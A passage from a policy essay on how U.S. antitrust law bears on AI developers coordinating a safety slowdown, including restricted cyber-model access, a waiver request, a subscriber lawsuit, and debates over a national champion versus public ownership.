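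#### Access to the strongest cyber models

Companies that want the most capable models for cybersecurity have fewer alternatives because developers restrict who can use them. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members use the company's Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AI Central writes that only members get the model, and cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act.

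The restriction is reasonable because a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can find them for attackers too. But a security company outside the group may lose customers to one inside it, even if both are equally trustworthy. The safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. A champion would make this problem worse because it would be the only company an outsider could ask for access. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, whoever runs the programme.

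### What may rivals agree on?

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. A good motive is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not bid against each other on price because cheap work might endanger the public.

This makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down, but they can already cooperate on safety in other ways.

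| What the companies do together | Position under existing law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and defences | Unlikely to cause problems, under a 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies |
| Carry out joint research | Allowed if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition; registered ventures avoid triple damages |
| Develop common safety procedures | Probably lawful if any limits on competition are needed for the safety work |
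| Agree on the pace of development or on release dates | Uncertain, and open to attack as a limit on output |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement covers technical information about threats and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI. The law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but the department's answer does not stop a customer from suing. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026.

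Lawyers disagree about how a slowdown would fare in court. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down at all. He says they should have stressed joint work on safety procedures and presented any delay as a result of that work. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful. His argument is sensible if the danger is real and the agreement is likely to prevent it, but the companies would have to persuade a judge of both.

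#### The request for a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that these would have included talks on joint limits to the pace of development. Sam Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

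The two positions differ less than they seem to, because companies can discuss safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But the request grew, or at least officials came to see it as larger. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) was describing it in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* as a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

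Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He explains in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that regulations could keep out new competitors and the exemption could let existing ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same complaint. Two antitrust officials from the Biden administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

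Subscribers also objected. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They claim that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to each company slowing down by itself. Their evidence comes from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an essay and several approving replies amount to an agreement, and they would also have to show that it harmed them.

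The companies do not appear to have obtained any exemption by early December. Congress had passed no new law on the matter eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. By then Amodei had changed his approach and proposed, on 30 November, a law that would, among other things, make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which it could do without anyone's permission.

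David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size, although some dangerous models might then go unregulated.

A merger would get around the Sherman Act in another way, because antitrust law does not treat a decision inside one company as an agreement between competitors. A champion could therefore slow down as much as it liked, and its customers would have less protection than the four subscribers are asking for. The merger would still need to pass antitrust review, and officials who reject a waiver for conversations might also refuse to let three companies become one.

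RCA's history helps explain why Amodei wanted written permission. In 1920 the Navy asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their patent differences, but the Justice Department still sued them ten years later. Similarly, a friendly meeting with Woodward would not protect AI companies from his successor.

### Two arguments against a champion

Sitaraman and Pascal reject the claim that the United States must depend on a few dominant AI companies to stay ahead of China. They want the government to own and run some data centres, cloud services and models alongside private ones. They also want it to regulate private industry rather like a public utility, so that companies cannot abuse their market power.

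Their best point is that a government that relies on contractors can lose the ability to tell whether it is getting good work at a fair price. Officials who build AI systems themselves would be better judges of what OpenAI or Anthropic tells them. The Navy had this advantage in 1919, when Hooper and his colleagues understood radio about as well as the companies did, though it gave them little power over RCA.

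The main difficulty is cost. A public system would have to buy the same scarce chips as everyone else, and keep buying them every few years to stay at the frontier. The government's existing pilot programme for researchers is small by comparison. Public computing for safety tests and military work seems affordable, but a public competitor to OpenAI's best model would be much harder to pay for.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite criticism in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" ownership, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical methods deserve support. Thierer thinks they would do this badly, because competition is how people find out which ideas work.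 He would address the risks with broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

The history of radio supports Thierer on this point. Officials backed the company with the alternator, and Marconi's short waves soon made the machine obsolete. But Thierer's argument works best when a market is already competitive. RCA refused to sell tubes because its patents gave it control of them, not because officials told it to.

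Both sides would therefore oppose a new RCA, but they would disagree about a case like Cursor's. A utility rule might have required OpenAI to supply its models to Cursor on the same terms as anyone else, unless it could show that SpaceX was likely to misuse them. Thierer's approach would leave the companies to negotiate, and they reached an agreement in about three months. Negotiation worked because Cursor could offer its customers other models in the meantime. If the cost of computing leaves only one or two developers at the frontier, a duty to supply will be much more useful.
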